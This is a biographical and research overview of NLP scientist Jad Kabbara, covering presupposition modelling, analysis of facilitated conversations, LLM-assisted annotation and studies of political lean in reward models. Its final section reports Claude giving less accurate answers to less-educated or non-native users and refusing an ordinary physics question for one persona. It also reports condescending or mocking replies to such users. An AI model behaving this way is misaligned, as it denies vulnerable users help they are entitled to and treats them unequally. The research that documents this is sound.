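# Jad Kabbara: career and research in natural language processing

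## Training at McGill and Mila, and the posts that followed

Jad Kabbara is a computer scientist who works in natural language processing (NLP), which builds programs to analyse or produce human language. He completed his doctorate at McGill University in Montreal in 2022 and joined the Center for Constructive Communication (CCC) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that November. At McGill he studied how programs handle meaning that speakers leave unstated. Since joining MIT he has worked mostly on recorded group conversations, the behaviour of chatbots and the datasets used to build AI systems.

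Nearly all of this work involves language models, programs that estimate which words are likely in a given context. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Researchers adapt an LLM to a narrower task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Usually, people or other models must first annotate the dataset by labelling each text with the answer the program should learn to give. Researchers also use labels to test a program, and its accuracy is the share of labelled examples on which its answer matches the label.

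### Education and posts

Kabbara studied engineering before moving into natural language processing. His McGill homepage, *Jad Kabbara*, last changed in October 2022, lists a bachelor's degree in computer and communications engineering from the American University of Beirut (2011), with a minor in history, and a master's in electrical and computer engineering from McGill (2014). Before turning to AI, he worked on wireless sensor networks, for healthcare at McGill and for monitoring rivers at the University of California, Berkeley.

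His master's thesis was on kernel adaptive filtering. An adaptive filter is an algorithm that revises its estimate of a signal with each new measurement. The kernel version compares each new measurement with stored ones, which lets it model nonlinear relationships. Kabbara aimed to improve tracking, so that the estimate catches up faster when the system behind the signal changes. He published on related methods with Ioannis Psaromiligkos in 2014 and 2016, so his signal-processing work overlapped with his first papers on language.

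His doctoral adviser was Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, an NLP researcher at McGill and at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Kabbara received the degree in May 2022, according to the *Jad Kabbara* page of the MIT Center for Constructive Communication (CCC), and Mila's *Jad Kabbara* page now lists him as an alumnus. In November 2022 he became a postdoc with Deb Roy, the MIT professor who directs the CCC. The centre, part of the MIT Media Lab, studies how people talk and listen to one another, online and in person, and builds tools to help them do it better. On his undated MIT homepage, Kabbara says he is interested in applying NLP there to problems of social media, communication and political discourse.

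In *Jad Kabbara*, a Media Lab post of 14 December, Diehl (2023) gave Kabbara's new title as research scientist and congratulated him on being named to MIT Technology Review's "Innovators Under 35" list for the Middle East and North Africa.

His current employer is less clear. The CCC heads his profile "Research Affiliate (IBM Research)", but the biography below still describes him as a research scientist at the centre. MIT News also called him a research scientist in February 2026, in its coverage of a chatbot study, and papers from April and July 2026 give MIT as his affiliation. Most likely, he has moved to IBM Research and kept a tie to the centre, and whoever changed the heading did not update the biography. The 2026 papers are consistent with this, since authors often list the affiliation under which they did the work. Neither his CCC profile nor his own homepages give a date for a move.

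His co-authors reflect the same career path. His author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, lists eight papers with Roy, six with Cheung and five with the computer scientist Ali Emami. The papers with Cheung date from 2016 to 2023 and include nearly all of his published research on unstated meaning.

### Teaching a program when "the" and "again" fit

Linguists distinguish semantics, the literal meaning of words and sentences, from pragmatics, the study of meaning that depends on context. In his thesis proposal, *Computational Investigations of Pragmatic Effects in Natural Language*, Kabbara (2019) argued that NLP had concentrated on semantics and that many of its tasks also need pragmatic knowledge. Within pragmatics, he chose to study presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted without stating it.

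*Let's do it "again"* (Cianflone, Feng and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "John is going to the restaurant again", which presupposes that John has been there before. The negated sentence, "John is not going to the restaurant again", still presupposes the earlier visit, and linguists use this test to tell a presupposition from an ordinary consequence of a sentence. The word "again" triggers the presupposition, and a writer can use it only where the context supplies an earlier visit. This turns an abstract question about shared assumptions into a concrete task for a program, which must decide whether "again" fits at a given point in a passage. The evidence may appear several sentences earlier and in different words.

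Kabbara's first substantial attempt at this kind of question dealt with a more common trigger, the article "the". "A man entered the room. The man turned on the TV" reads normally, but swapping "a man" and "the man" makes it odd because "the man" presupposes a man the reader can already identify. In *Capturing Pragmatic Knowledge in Article Usage Prediction using LSTMs*, Kabbara, Feng and Cheung (2016) deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from a standard collection of Wall Street Journal text, then trained neural networks to choose between "the", "a" or "an", and no article for each noun phrase.

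A program that always answers "no article" gets 67.70% of these right. The three authors reimplemented an earlier method built on hand-designed grammatical features, and it got 93.07%. Their best network got 96.63%, roughly halving the errors. It was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a standard tool in NLP at the time, which processes text word by word and carries a running internal state forward.

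Most of the improvement came from letting the network use more text. Without part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on), accuracy was between 84 and 86% when the input went back only to the previous noun. The same networks scored about 96% with a 50-word window that could include earlier sentences. Attention, a technique that lets a network weight some words more heavily than others, added less than half a percentage point.

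To see how the wider context helped, Kabbara and colleagues examined 200 of the 957 cases that the best short-context network got wrong and the best wide-context network got right. They judged that 108 called for some understanding of the context, such as recognising that two different nouns referred to the same thing. Most of the other 92 were fixed expressions like "the other day". The researchers took this as a sign that such networks could capture pragmatic knowledge. That reading is generous, because a person would need to reason about the context in those 108 cases, but a network can choose the right article without doing so.

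The 2018 paper moved on to adverbs. Cianflone, Feng and Kabbara contributed equally to it, with Cheung as the fourth author, and it won the best paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The researchers collected passages containing "again", "also", "still", "too" or "yet" and deleted the adverb. They also collected counterexamples in which the word the adverb had modified, usually a verb, appeared without any of the five adverbs. The program had to decide which passages had lost an adverb. Without the matched words, it could have learned that certain verbs tend to go with "again" and ignored the rest of the passage.

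The paper's technical contribution was a form of attention that adds nothing for the network to learn. An LSTM produces a vector (a list of numbers) $h_t$ for each word position $t$. In the plain version of the classifier, the program averages these vectors, so that every word counts equally, and passes the average to a final layer that outputs the decision. Attention replaces the equal weights with unequal ones, and usually the network needs extra parameters, numbers that it adjusts during training, to work those weights out. Cianflone and colleagues computed them from the vectors that the LSTM had already produced. They placed the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$ and multiplied the matrix by itself:

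$$M = H^\top H$$

Each entry $M_{ij}$ measures how well the vectors for words $i$ and $j$ match. Next they rescaled every row of $M$ so that its entries are positive and add up to one. In the resulting matrix, $M^r$, row $i$ shows how word $i$ spreads its attention over the whole passage. Averaging the rows gives a vector $\beta$, which records how much attention each word receives on average. One more multiplication yields the final weights:

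$$\alpha = M^{r\top}\beta$$

A word scores highly when the words that attend to it are themselves prominent. The weighted average $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ then replaces the unweighted average as input to the final layer. The procedure only multiplies, rescales and averages, so it adds no parameters to the plain LSTM, and a bigger network can't explain any difference in accuracy. The intuition for "again" is that two mentions of John and a restaurant should produce matching vectors, which reinforce each other.

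The attention model's gains were small. It came out ahead in 10 of 14 comparisons by the authors' count, but in four of those it led the plain LSTM by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It did best on "also", scoring 82.42% against the LSTM's 81.48%. It got 8,016 of those test cases right that the LSTM got wrong, while the LSTM got 6,819 right that the attention model got wrong. On the small Wall Street Journal test set, its lead was nearly two points, or about nine of 482 passages.

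Both networks did badly on "again", the adverb in the paper's title. They scored about 62%, where guessing gives 50%, with the plain LSTM very slightly ahead. On "yet", logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, beat both networks. The paper does not explain why "also" was so much easier than the other adverbs.

Some of the predictions counted as errors may be reasonable. One test passage described people who "place personal success and money above family", and the model was marked wrong for predicting a missing adverb. The authors conceded that a person could easily read "still place" there. Only the original wording counts as correct, although many passages would read well with or without the adverb. Without a human score on the same test, it is hard to know how far 62% falls below what people could achieve.

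Kabbara and Cheung then applied the article model to automatic summarisation. Many summarisers are extractive, meaning that they copy whole sentences from a document and drop the rest. A copied sentence can therefore presuppose information that the summary leaves out. Kabbara and Cheung (2021), in *Post-Editing Extractive Summaries by Definiteness Prediction*, gave the example of a report about a suspicious package, in which an early sentence introduces a student and a later one says that police questioned "the student". If the summariser copies only the later sentence, the reader doesn't know who "the student" is. Changing "the" to "a" fixes this. Their system ran each finished summary through a network that predicted whether to keep, change or remove the article in each noun phrase. They preferred this light edit to rewriting the summary because programs that generate their own wording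 were prone to factual mistakes.

Three native English speakers compared 100 original and edited summaries for each of four pairings of summariser and dataset, covering news stories and biomedical papers. They did not know which version was which, and on average they preferred the edited one about three times as often as the original. Because they were choosing the more coherent, readable or fluent passage, the result is evidence that the editing improved readability, but it does not show whether every change kept the meaning of the source.

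The paper also tempered some of the optimism of 2016. Although the system's edits helped readers, Kabbara and Cheung examined how it made its choices and concluded that it was relying on local cues tied to the writing style of the articles and summaries rather than reasoning about the context.

### Testing whether models reason about presupposition

By then NLP had largely moved from LSTMs to transformers, a newer network design also used in today's LLMs. Two widely used examples were Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa. In *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, Kabbara and Cheung (2022) asked whether these models did any better, and whether their correct answers reflected an understanding of presupposition. The paper won the best short paper award at COLING 2022, the International Conference on Computational Linguistics.

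Kabbara and Cheung tested both models on natural language inference (NLI), in which a program must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "Alice's painting is amazing" presupposes, and so entails, "Alice has a painting". They fine-tuned the models on a large general-purpose NLI dataset, then tested them on ImpPres, a set of sentence pairs that other researchers had generated from templates to cover particular kinds of presupposition. BERT scored 85% on held-out general examples. On the nine presupposition types in ImpPres, its scores ranged from 11.1% to 70.6%, where random guessing would get about a third.

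The 70.6% was for possessives like "Alice's painting". To create what they called contrastive cases, the researchers removed the possessed noun from the premise, leaving "Alice is amazing", and kept the hypothesis "Alice has a painting". The new premise has no bearing on whether she has one, so the correct answer is always "neutral". In a hand check of 100 altered pairs, the new label was right every time. A program that had understood the original pairs should have no trouble with these, but BERT's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.4% and RoBERTa's from 64.8% to 35.2%.

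Once the noun was gone, BERT kept its label for only four of the 707 pairs it had labelled as entailment. But of the 941 pairs it had labelled as contradictions, it gave 529 the same label again, although no contradiction remained. The presupposition can't have produced those 529 answers the first time, because BERT repeated them after the presupposition had been removed.

Replacing people's names in the premise hurt performance more. The two statements then concerned different people, so "neutral" was again the correct answer, but BERT's accuracy on the possessives fell from 70.6% to 26.3%. On some types where BERT had scored very poorly, swapping names raised its score, but Kabbara and Cheung put little weight on those results. Changes that should have ruined performance often didn't. BERT still scored 52.2% on the possessives when the words were shuffled at random, and cutting off the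 second half of the premise improved accuracy in 13 of 18 comparisons across the two models.

Kabbara and Cheung then examined 100 of BERT's answers for each type, looking for cues it might be using. In sentences such as "It is Helen that talked about Cheryl", BERT was right every time the hypothesis contained "no one", where the correct answer was contradiction, but on only 53% of the others. In pairs built on a change of state, where "Rene might have hidden" leaves open whether Rene hid, BERT predicted entailment 85% of the time when both statements shared a verb, always wrongly. These percentages come from small groups of examples that Kabbara and Cheung sorted after seeing the answers, so the exact figures are less reliable than the contrastive tests. But both kinds of evidence agree, and they concluded that the models seemed to be exploiting surface cues instead of reasoning about presupposition.

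In *Investigating the Effect of Pre-finetuning BERT Models on NLI Involving Presuppositions*, Kabbara and Cheung (2023) tested whether an extra round of training before the usual fine-tuning could fix this. Kabbara was at MIT when the paper appeared but had done most of the work at McGill. The extra training used three tasks that linguists connect with presupposition: classifying how two neighbouring stretches of text relate, telling a coherent passage from a shuffled one, and detecting sarcasm. They included sarcasm on the idea that a sarcastic speaker relies on a shared assumption that they cannot mean what they said. Each task used two datasets, and one of the sarcasm datasets mixed headlines from the Huffington Post with satirical ones from The Onion.

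All six datasets raised BERT's average accuracy on the presupposition types, from 44.80% to between 45.67 and 47.42%. The controls are the more interesting part, because any extra training might have helped:

| Training added before the usual fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.80% |
| The three related tasks, one at a time | 45.67–47.42% |
| The same tasks with randomly shuffled labels | 41.81–43.99% |
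| The same texts, used only for word prediction | 39.76–45.67% |
| Tagging parts of speech | 42.61% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 41.83% |

The choice of task appears to matter, since unrelated tasks and scrambled labels made BERT worse. But the best gain was only 2.6 points, the model still got more than half the questions wrong, and the paper reports one accuracy per setting with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. Not every type of sentence benefited, and on sentences with "both", one of the coherence datasets lowered accuracy from 32.62% to 24.32%. On the type where BERT originally scored 11.10%, the best result was 20.90%, which is still worse than guessing.

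Kabbara and Cheung also noted that the ImpPres sentences come from templates and can sound unnatural. Other researchers had already used real text in *NOPE* (2021), which drew its sentences from a large corpus of American English. *NOPE* found that models of this generation mostly handled simple presuppositions correctly but were poor at following how human judgements shift with context.

BERT and RoBERTa are now old models, and the scores above are out of date. Newer models are more accurate but have drawn a similar criticism. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, found that models broadly matched human judgements on sentences such as "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", but mostly failed to change their answers when an altered phrase removed the presupposition. The newest models tested, versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion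 parameters each, are tiny by current standards, so the results are poor evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

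## Using language models to study group conversations

At MIT, Kabbara moved from studying single sentences to studying recorded discussions that last about an hour. In these discussions, a trained facilitator asks a small group prepared questions and encourages people to describe their own experiences rather than argue for opinions. The CCC studies such conversations with Cortico, a nonprofit that runs the Fora platform. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024) describes how Cortico's partners record the discussions, look for themes across them, and let other groups and civic leaders hear what people said.

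The 2023 Innovators Under 35 citation describes Kabbara's project as an alternative to social media, which it links to social fragmentation and polarisation. The conversations are meant to include people whose stories rarely appear in surveys, the media or public debate. Kabbara aimed to use generative AI to automate the understanding of the recordings. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication says he leads its research on this. He is also the last-listed author on the four main papers, a position often given to a senior researcher who supervised the work, but his own contribution is hard to separate from his co-authors'.

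### The Fora collection

Kabbara, Roy and Hope Schroeder, also at MIT, published the Fora collection in 2024. It contains 262 conversations and 39,911 speaker turns, where a turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks. Partner organisations held the conversations between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as education, elections and public health. The conversations average 66 minutes and total nearly 290 hours.

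The three researchers annotated about a quarter of the turns, more than 10,000 in all. They labelled the ways participants shared something personal and the strategies facilitators used. They then tested how well models could detect these behaviours automatically, to set a baseline for later systems. They also examined how facilitators' behaviour related to turn-taking and personal sharing.

Other groups have since used the Fora collection. *CIG* (2026), a University of Melbourne study, used it to measure information gain in deliberation. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) combined it with written online discussions and noted the informal style of Fora's facilitators, who use phrases like "feel free". In Fora, only a designated facilitator's comments count as facilitation, while one of the study's other datasets also counts comments by ordinary users.

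### Giving excerpts their context back

Few people will listen to a whole conversation, so the CCC and Cortico share short excerpts. But an excerpt may depend on something said half an hour earlier. Kabbara had encountered a smaller version of this problem in his doctoral work, where a summary could mention "the student" without introducing one.

In *Bridging Context Gaps*, Mohanty, Xuan and colleagues (2024) tried to use LLMs to add missing context to conversation excerpts. They started from 1,774 excerpts that people had highlighted in 177 Fora conversations. In one, a speaker hopes to become an electrician and offer discounts so that everyone nearby can have affordable housing. The model added that he lives in Pittston, Maine, and was answering a question about how his career might help his community.

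The researchers gave GPT-4o the excerpt and the full transcript, with one of two prompts. The open prompt was a request for information that would make the excerpt easier to understand. The guided prompt listed what to look for: the speaker's background and relevant experiences, the question or remark that prompted the statement, and any places or events that mattered. In both prompts, the researchers told the model to add only information from the transcript. Evaluators recruited online then rated 90 excerpts, with and without the added context, on scales from 1 to 5.

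| Average rating | Excerpt alone | Open prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.43 | 4.11 | 4.13 |
| Completeness | 3.07 | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Agreement with the speaker's view | 3.57 | 4.01 | 3.99 |
| Empathy for the speaker | 3.50 | 3.59 | 3.66 |

Evaluators reported clearly better comprehension, though self-ratings are weaker evidence than a test would be. There is less evidence that empathy improved. The survey measured it by asking whether evaluators could feel the speaker's emotions, and only the guided prompt produced a statistically significant gain, of 0.16 points. Agreement with the speaker rose by more than twice as much. Perhaps people found the views more reasonable once they understood them. Still, a paragraph meant to explain a speaker's views also made readers more likely to agree with them, which matters if a model is writing introductions to opinions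 about housing or policing.

Mohanty and colleagues also checked the added details against details that people had collected from the transcripts. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrong answers and omissions. With the guided prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the speaker's name but 0.48 on related personal experiences and 0.34 on where the conversation took place. The open prompt did better on location (0.51) and on the question the speaker was responding to (0.74 against 0.52).

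Length probably explains part of this, since the guided contexts averaged about 55 words and the open ones 267. In a later comparison of three models, GPT-4o's guided contexts averaged 296 words, and it scored 0.78 on experiences and 0.77 on location. GPT-4o also extracted the details from the contexts for comparison, so its misreadings could have affected the results.

The models were also poor at identifying terms a stranger wouldn't know, such as the abbreviation for a local school district. Evaluators flagged unexplained terms in 128 of their 433 responses, and the system had dealt with only 55 of those cases.

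### Measuring whether people respond to one another

It is harder to tell from a transcript whether anyone was listening than who spoke. In *Computational Analysis of Conversation Dynamics through Participant Responsivity*, Hughes, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure listening by finding which earlier turns, if any, each turn responds to, and compared two methods of doing this.

The simpler method looks for similar text. A model called MPNet converts each turn into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For each turn $i$, the researchers computed its cosine similarity to each of the ten turns before it:

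$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

If the result exceeded a threshold, they counted turn $i$ as a response to turn $j$.

The other method uses an LLM, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three stages:

1. The model reads a turn and the ten before it, and lists the turns it responds to.
2. For each linked pair, the model quotes the words that respond and the words they respond to.
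3. The model classifies the response as substantive or mechanical. A substantive response answers a meaningful question, or builds on or asks about what someone said. A mechanical one only acknowledges it or moves the conversation along.

A response with elements of both counts as substantive. Because LLMs can answer differently each time, the researchers ran the first and third stages three times and kept only labels that appeared at least twice.

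In an invented exchange, a facilitator asks what would make the neighbourhood feel safer (turn 1). Ana says the street lights on her block have been out since spring (turn 2). The facilitator thanks her and invites Ben to speak (turn 3). Ben says he now drives his daughter home from football practice (turn 4). Ben doesn't mention the street lights, so text similarity might well miss the connection. An LLM could infer that he drives her because the street is dark. It should link turn 4 to both Ana's remark and the original question, and label both responses substantive. The facilitator's thanks to Ana would count as mechanical.

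To score agreement, the researchers divided the number of links that two annotators both chose by the number that at least one of them chose, a measure known as the Jaccard index. If the model links Ben's turn to turns 1 and 2 but a person links it only to turn 2, they share one link out of two and score 0.5.

The LLMs agreed with the human annotators much more than text similarity did. Text similarity's agreement with any other method never exceeded 0.32. The annotators' agreement with one another averaged only 0.592, and Hughes and colleagues found the LLMs' agreement with them roughly comparable. Adding worked examples to the prompts generally lowered agreement.

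On a separate set of 100 snippets, humans and LLMs agreed on 91.9% of the possible links. This figure is inflated by the 81.3% of cases where both said there was no link. Both marked a link in 10.6%, only the humans did in 3.3%, and only the LLMs did in 4.8%. Without the shared no-link cases, the Jaccard index is about 0.57, close to the level of agreement between people.

Some disagreements between the LLMs and humans arise because a turn can have more than one valid link. In one Fora conversation, a facilitator asked for stories about participants' backgrounds and later invited a particular woman to speak. She said she had grown up Catholic. Both LLMs linked her turn to the original question, while the human majority linked it to the invitation just before it, so their agreement on that turn was zero. The researchers thought both links were valid. Text similarity linked her turn to another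 participant's story about being adopted, which was a similar kind of story but not what she was responding to.

The results also give some support to the emphasis on personal stories. In two conversations with story labels, about 30% of responses to stories were mechanical, compared with about 40% of responses to other turns. Two conversations are a small sample, and the main annotation task didn't ask people to separate substantive from mechanical responses, so that distinction is less well tested than the links.

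The researchers then sorted 101 conversations into groups using 12 measures, including how evenly people shared speaking time. They added games, a citizens' assembly and youth discussions to the Fora material. The group with the least facilitator speaking time had the most substantive responses, and the large, facilitator-dominated group had the fewest. But in another group with many substantive responses, facilitators took a large share of the turns and kept them short. This fits the idea that facilitators should speak briefly, but it can't show that brevity caused the substantive responses, since the groups also differed in size and purpose.

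Newer models may do better. *Point of Order* (2025) reported that GPT-5's judgments of whether a reply addressed a question agreed well with people's. But that task is easier because it involves only a question and the turn that follows it.

### When annotators see a model's suggestions

One way to label so much conversation is to have a model propose labels and people approve them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance. It had four conditions, 7,000 annotations and 350 annotators, although the number of annotators is 410 in another version of the paper.

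The main test used 200 quotes from New York conversations about COVID-19, held with the city's health department. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions. Five annotators read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One set of annotators worked without help. Another saw GPT-4's labels listed as suggestions, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the test with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

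The suggestions saved no time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked basic understanding.

The unassisted crowd chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. Annotators who saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87% of them, even when told that they came from AI. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the unassisted labels, its average F1 score was 0.47. The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the equivalent test.

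Text suggestions from GPT-4 could change what a reader learns about a community. In the unassisted labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motivations for health decisions, with 4 cases. With the suggestions, it had 19. A health department could reasonably plan a different vaccine campaign depending on which count it used.

The experiment shows that a model can't be tested fairly against labels it helped to produce, but it doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. Unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another, and some of the model's suggestions may have included themes they had missed. Comparing the assisted labels with those community workers had given to quotes from the same conversations might have helped settle the question, but the experiment used the unassisted crowdworkers' labels as its benchmark. The authors also note that crowdworkers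 may be easier to sway than people who know the subject or the community.

So for the CCC, a person's approval is a weak check on a model's interpretation of a conversation. Schroeder and colleagues recommend caution suited to the task and suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative labels might reduce its influence on people's labels, though they tested neither idea. A stronger check is to have people label a sample before they see any model output, then score the model against those labels. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, called human-generated validation labels essential after finding that GPT-4's performance varied widely between tasks. The responsivity study did compare its models with people's own annotations.

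More recently, Gu, Li and colleagues concluded in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2026) that LLMs help human annotators but are not good enough to work independently. Researchers usually take agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but teams that use LLMs as assistants will need another check, because showing annotators a model's labels can raise agreement. In the New York experiment, all five annotators chose the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the form had already highlighted it.

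## Testing language models for political bias and unequal treatment

Kabbara has co-written studies testing whether language models favour one political side or serve some users worse than others. Suyash Fulay and Elinor Poole-Dayan, both then graduate students at MIT, led two of these at the CCC. Two more, both from 2026, came from Kabbara's collaboration with Ali Emami of Emory University.

### Political lean in reward models

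When a company turns a language model into a chatbot, it often trains a second model, called a reward model, to score the chatbot's answers. It then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, so they can pick up people's political opinions along with their taste in answers.

Earlier research had found that language models move to the political left during the stage of training that developers use to make them helpful, harmless and truthful. Because developers pursue these aims together, it is hard to tell which one causes the shift. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of truthfulness in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Kabbara is the last of its seven authors, and MIT News, in *Study: Some language reward models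 exhibit political bias*, named him and Fulay as the team's leaders.

The researchers first needed a way to measure political lean. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote growth. They then compared the average scores a reward model gave to the two sides:

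$$\text{lean} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{left}} - \bar{r}_{\text{right}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary within each side. A positive result means that the model gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on human preferences, leaned left. The lean was greatest in the largest model, although the three also differed in their training data.

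Next, the team trained its own reward models on pairs of true and false statements, teaching them to score the true one higher. The statements came from four datasets, which covered claims based on Wikipedia, science exam questions (SciQ), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers used each dataset to train three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements got the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left, and this comparison is fairer than the first because the models shared a design and training data. Kabbara told MIT News that the team was "quite surprised to see this persist".

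To check whether political content in the factual datasets explained the result, the researchers searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches. They found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training.

The lean could also have come from writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler program that looks only at runs of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, its lean was similar to that of the larger models, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to theirs.

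The results by topic give only limited support to the idea that the models lean left because the facts favour the left on some issues, especially climate change. Reward models trained on human preferences had one of their strongest left leans on climate. In those trained on facts, the strongest lean was on labour unions, and the lean on climate was not significantly different from the baseline. Both sets of models scored right-leaning statements on taxation higher than left-leaning ones.

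Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* gives two remaining possibilities: no dataset is completely objective, or the models already associate truth with a political side before the extra training begins. Later work makes the second more plausible. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten reward models and found that they inherit differences in values from the language models they are built on (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). But the researchers measured values more generally, so their result does not settle whether the models associate truth with a political side.

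The 2024 study's main weakness is that it lacked a control of the kind Kabbara had used in his 2023 presupposition work. Reward models trained on shuffled labels, or on a task unrelated to truth, would have shown how much of the political lean came from learning to recognise true statements. Without them, the study shows that training on facts doesn't guarantee political neutrality, but it can't establish that training a model to recognise truth makes it left-wing. It also tested only reward models, whose scores are one of several influences on a finished chatbot.

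Other research supports the broader pattern. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviewed studies of chatbots and concluded that most leading models lean mildly to strongly left on highly polarised topics, though some positions lean right, depending on the subject.

### Answers that change with the user

Poole-Dayan, a co-author of the political bias paper, led the next study as a master's student. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) asked whether a model gives worse answers when the user appears to have little education, speak poor English or come from outside the United States.

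Kabbara and his colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3 the 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ. They placed a short first-person biography before each question. One is of Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another is of Alexei, from a small Russian village, who writes that he had "not much school there" and likes fishing and old cars. As a control, the models also answered the questions with no biography.

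On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less-educated users and for the non-native speakers. SciQ gave a more mixed picture, and GPT-4's small losses there were not statistically significant. A further test compared biographies that differed only in education, for one American and one Iranian user. The table gives each model's accuracy with no biography, then the change in percentage points that each biography produced:

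| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | +4.4 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +6.0 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7% | −21.3 | −14.4 | −11.7 | −22.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | −1.7 | −4.1 | −0.8 | −12.0 |
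| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | −1.5 | −3.9 | −0.8 | −26.3 |

Most of the evidence for unequal treatment in this table comes from Claude. GPT-4's results barely changed. Llama lost accuracy on SciQ with every biography, and did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less-educated Iranian. This looks more like a general effect of adding a biography than bias against a group.

Kabbara told MIT News that the negative effects of these traits "compound in concerning ways", and Claude's SciQ scores fit that description. Compared with no biography, its score fell 3.9 points with the biography of a less-educated American, 0.8 with that of an educated Iranian, and 26.3 with that of a less-educated Iranian. The researchers matched the biographies' wording within each country but not between countries, so some of that gap may reflect differences in wording. With another set of biographies,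 Claude scored about 80% on SciQ for less-educated Iranians, roughly ten points higher than with the first set. The effect has the same direction in both sets, but its size depends heavily on how the biography is written.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when no biography was given. These refusals count against its accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% in both cases. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less-educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users.

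Poole-Dayan and colleagues give examples in the extended version of the paper, first posted in June 2024. When asked which bombs release more of their energy as heat, Claude correctly answered nuclear if the question came without a biography. It told the less-educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Kabbara told MIT News that training meant to align models with human preferences may encourage them to "withhold information from certain users" to avoid misleading them. This is a hypothesis, since the study did not vary how the models were trained.

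Some of the other examples suggest that Claude may sometimes have taken the biography as a character to play. The instructions didn't say what to do with the biography, and in a reply about investing, Claude wrote in broken English about life in "my village". Mocking dialect is a bad response to a real user either way, but a model imitating someone with little schooling might choose wrong answers to stay in character. That would be a different fault from giving a user worse information because of who they are.

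The biographies are the study's main weakness. GPT-4 wrote most of them in response to requests for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and the authors acknowledge that such biographies can be caricatures. The authors also adapted six biographies from the web pages of real PhD students and found no systematic difference between real and synthetic ones. But PhD students can only represent educated users, so this check doesn't cover the less-educated biographies that produced the largest effects.

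The models tested also date from early 2024, although the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in January 2026. Newer tests suggest that the way people write still affects model performance. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7% when the questions used English typical of Arabic, French, German, Japanese or Mandarin speakers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on writing tasks and found substantially lower-quality responses to the least fluent prompts.

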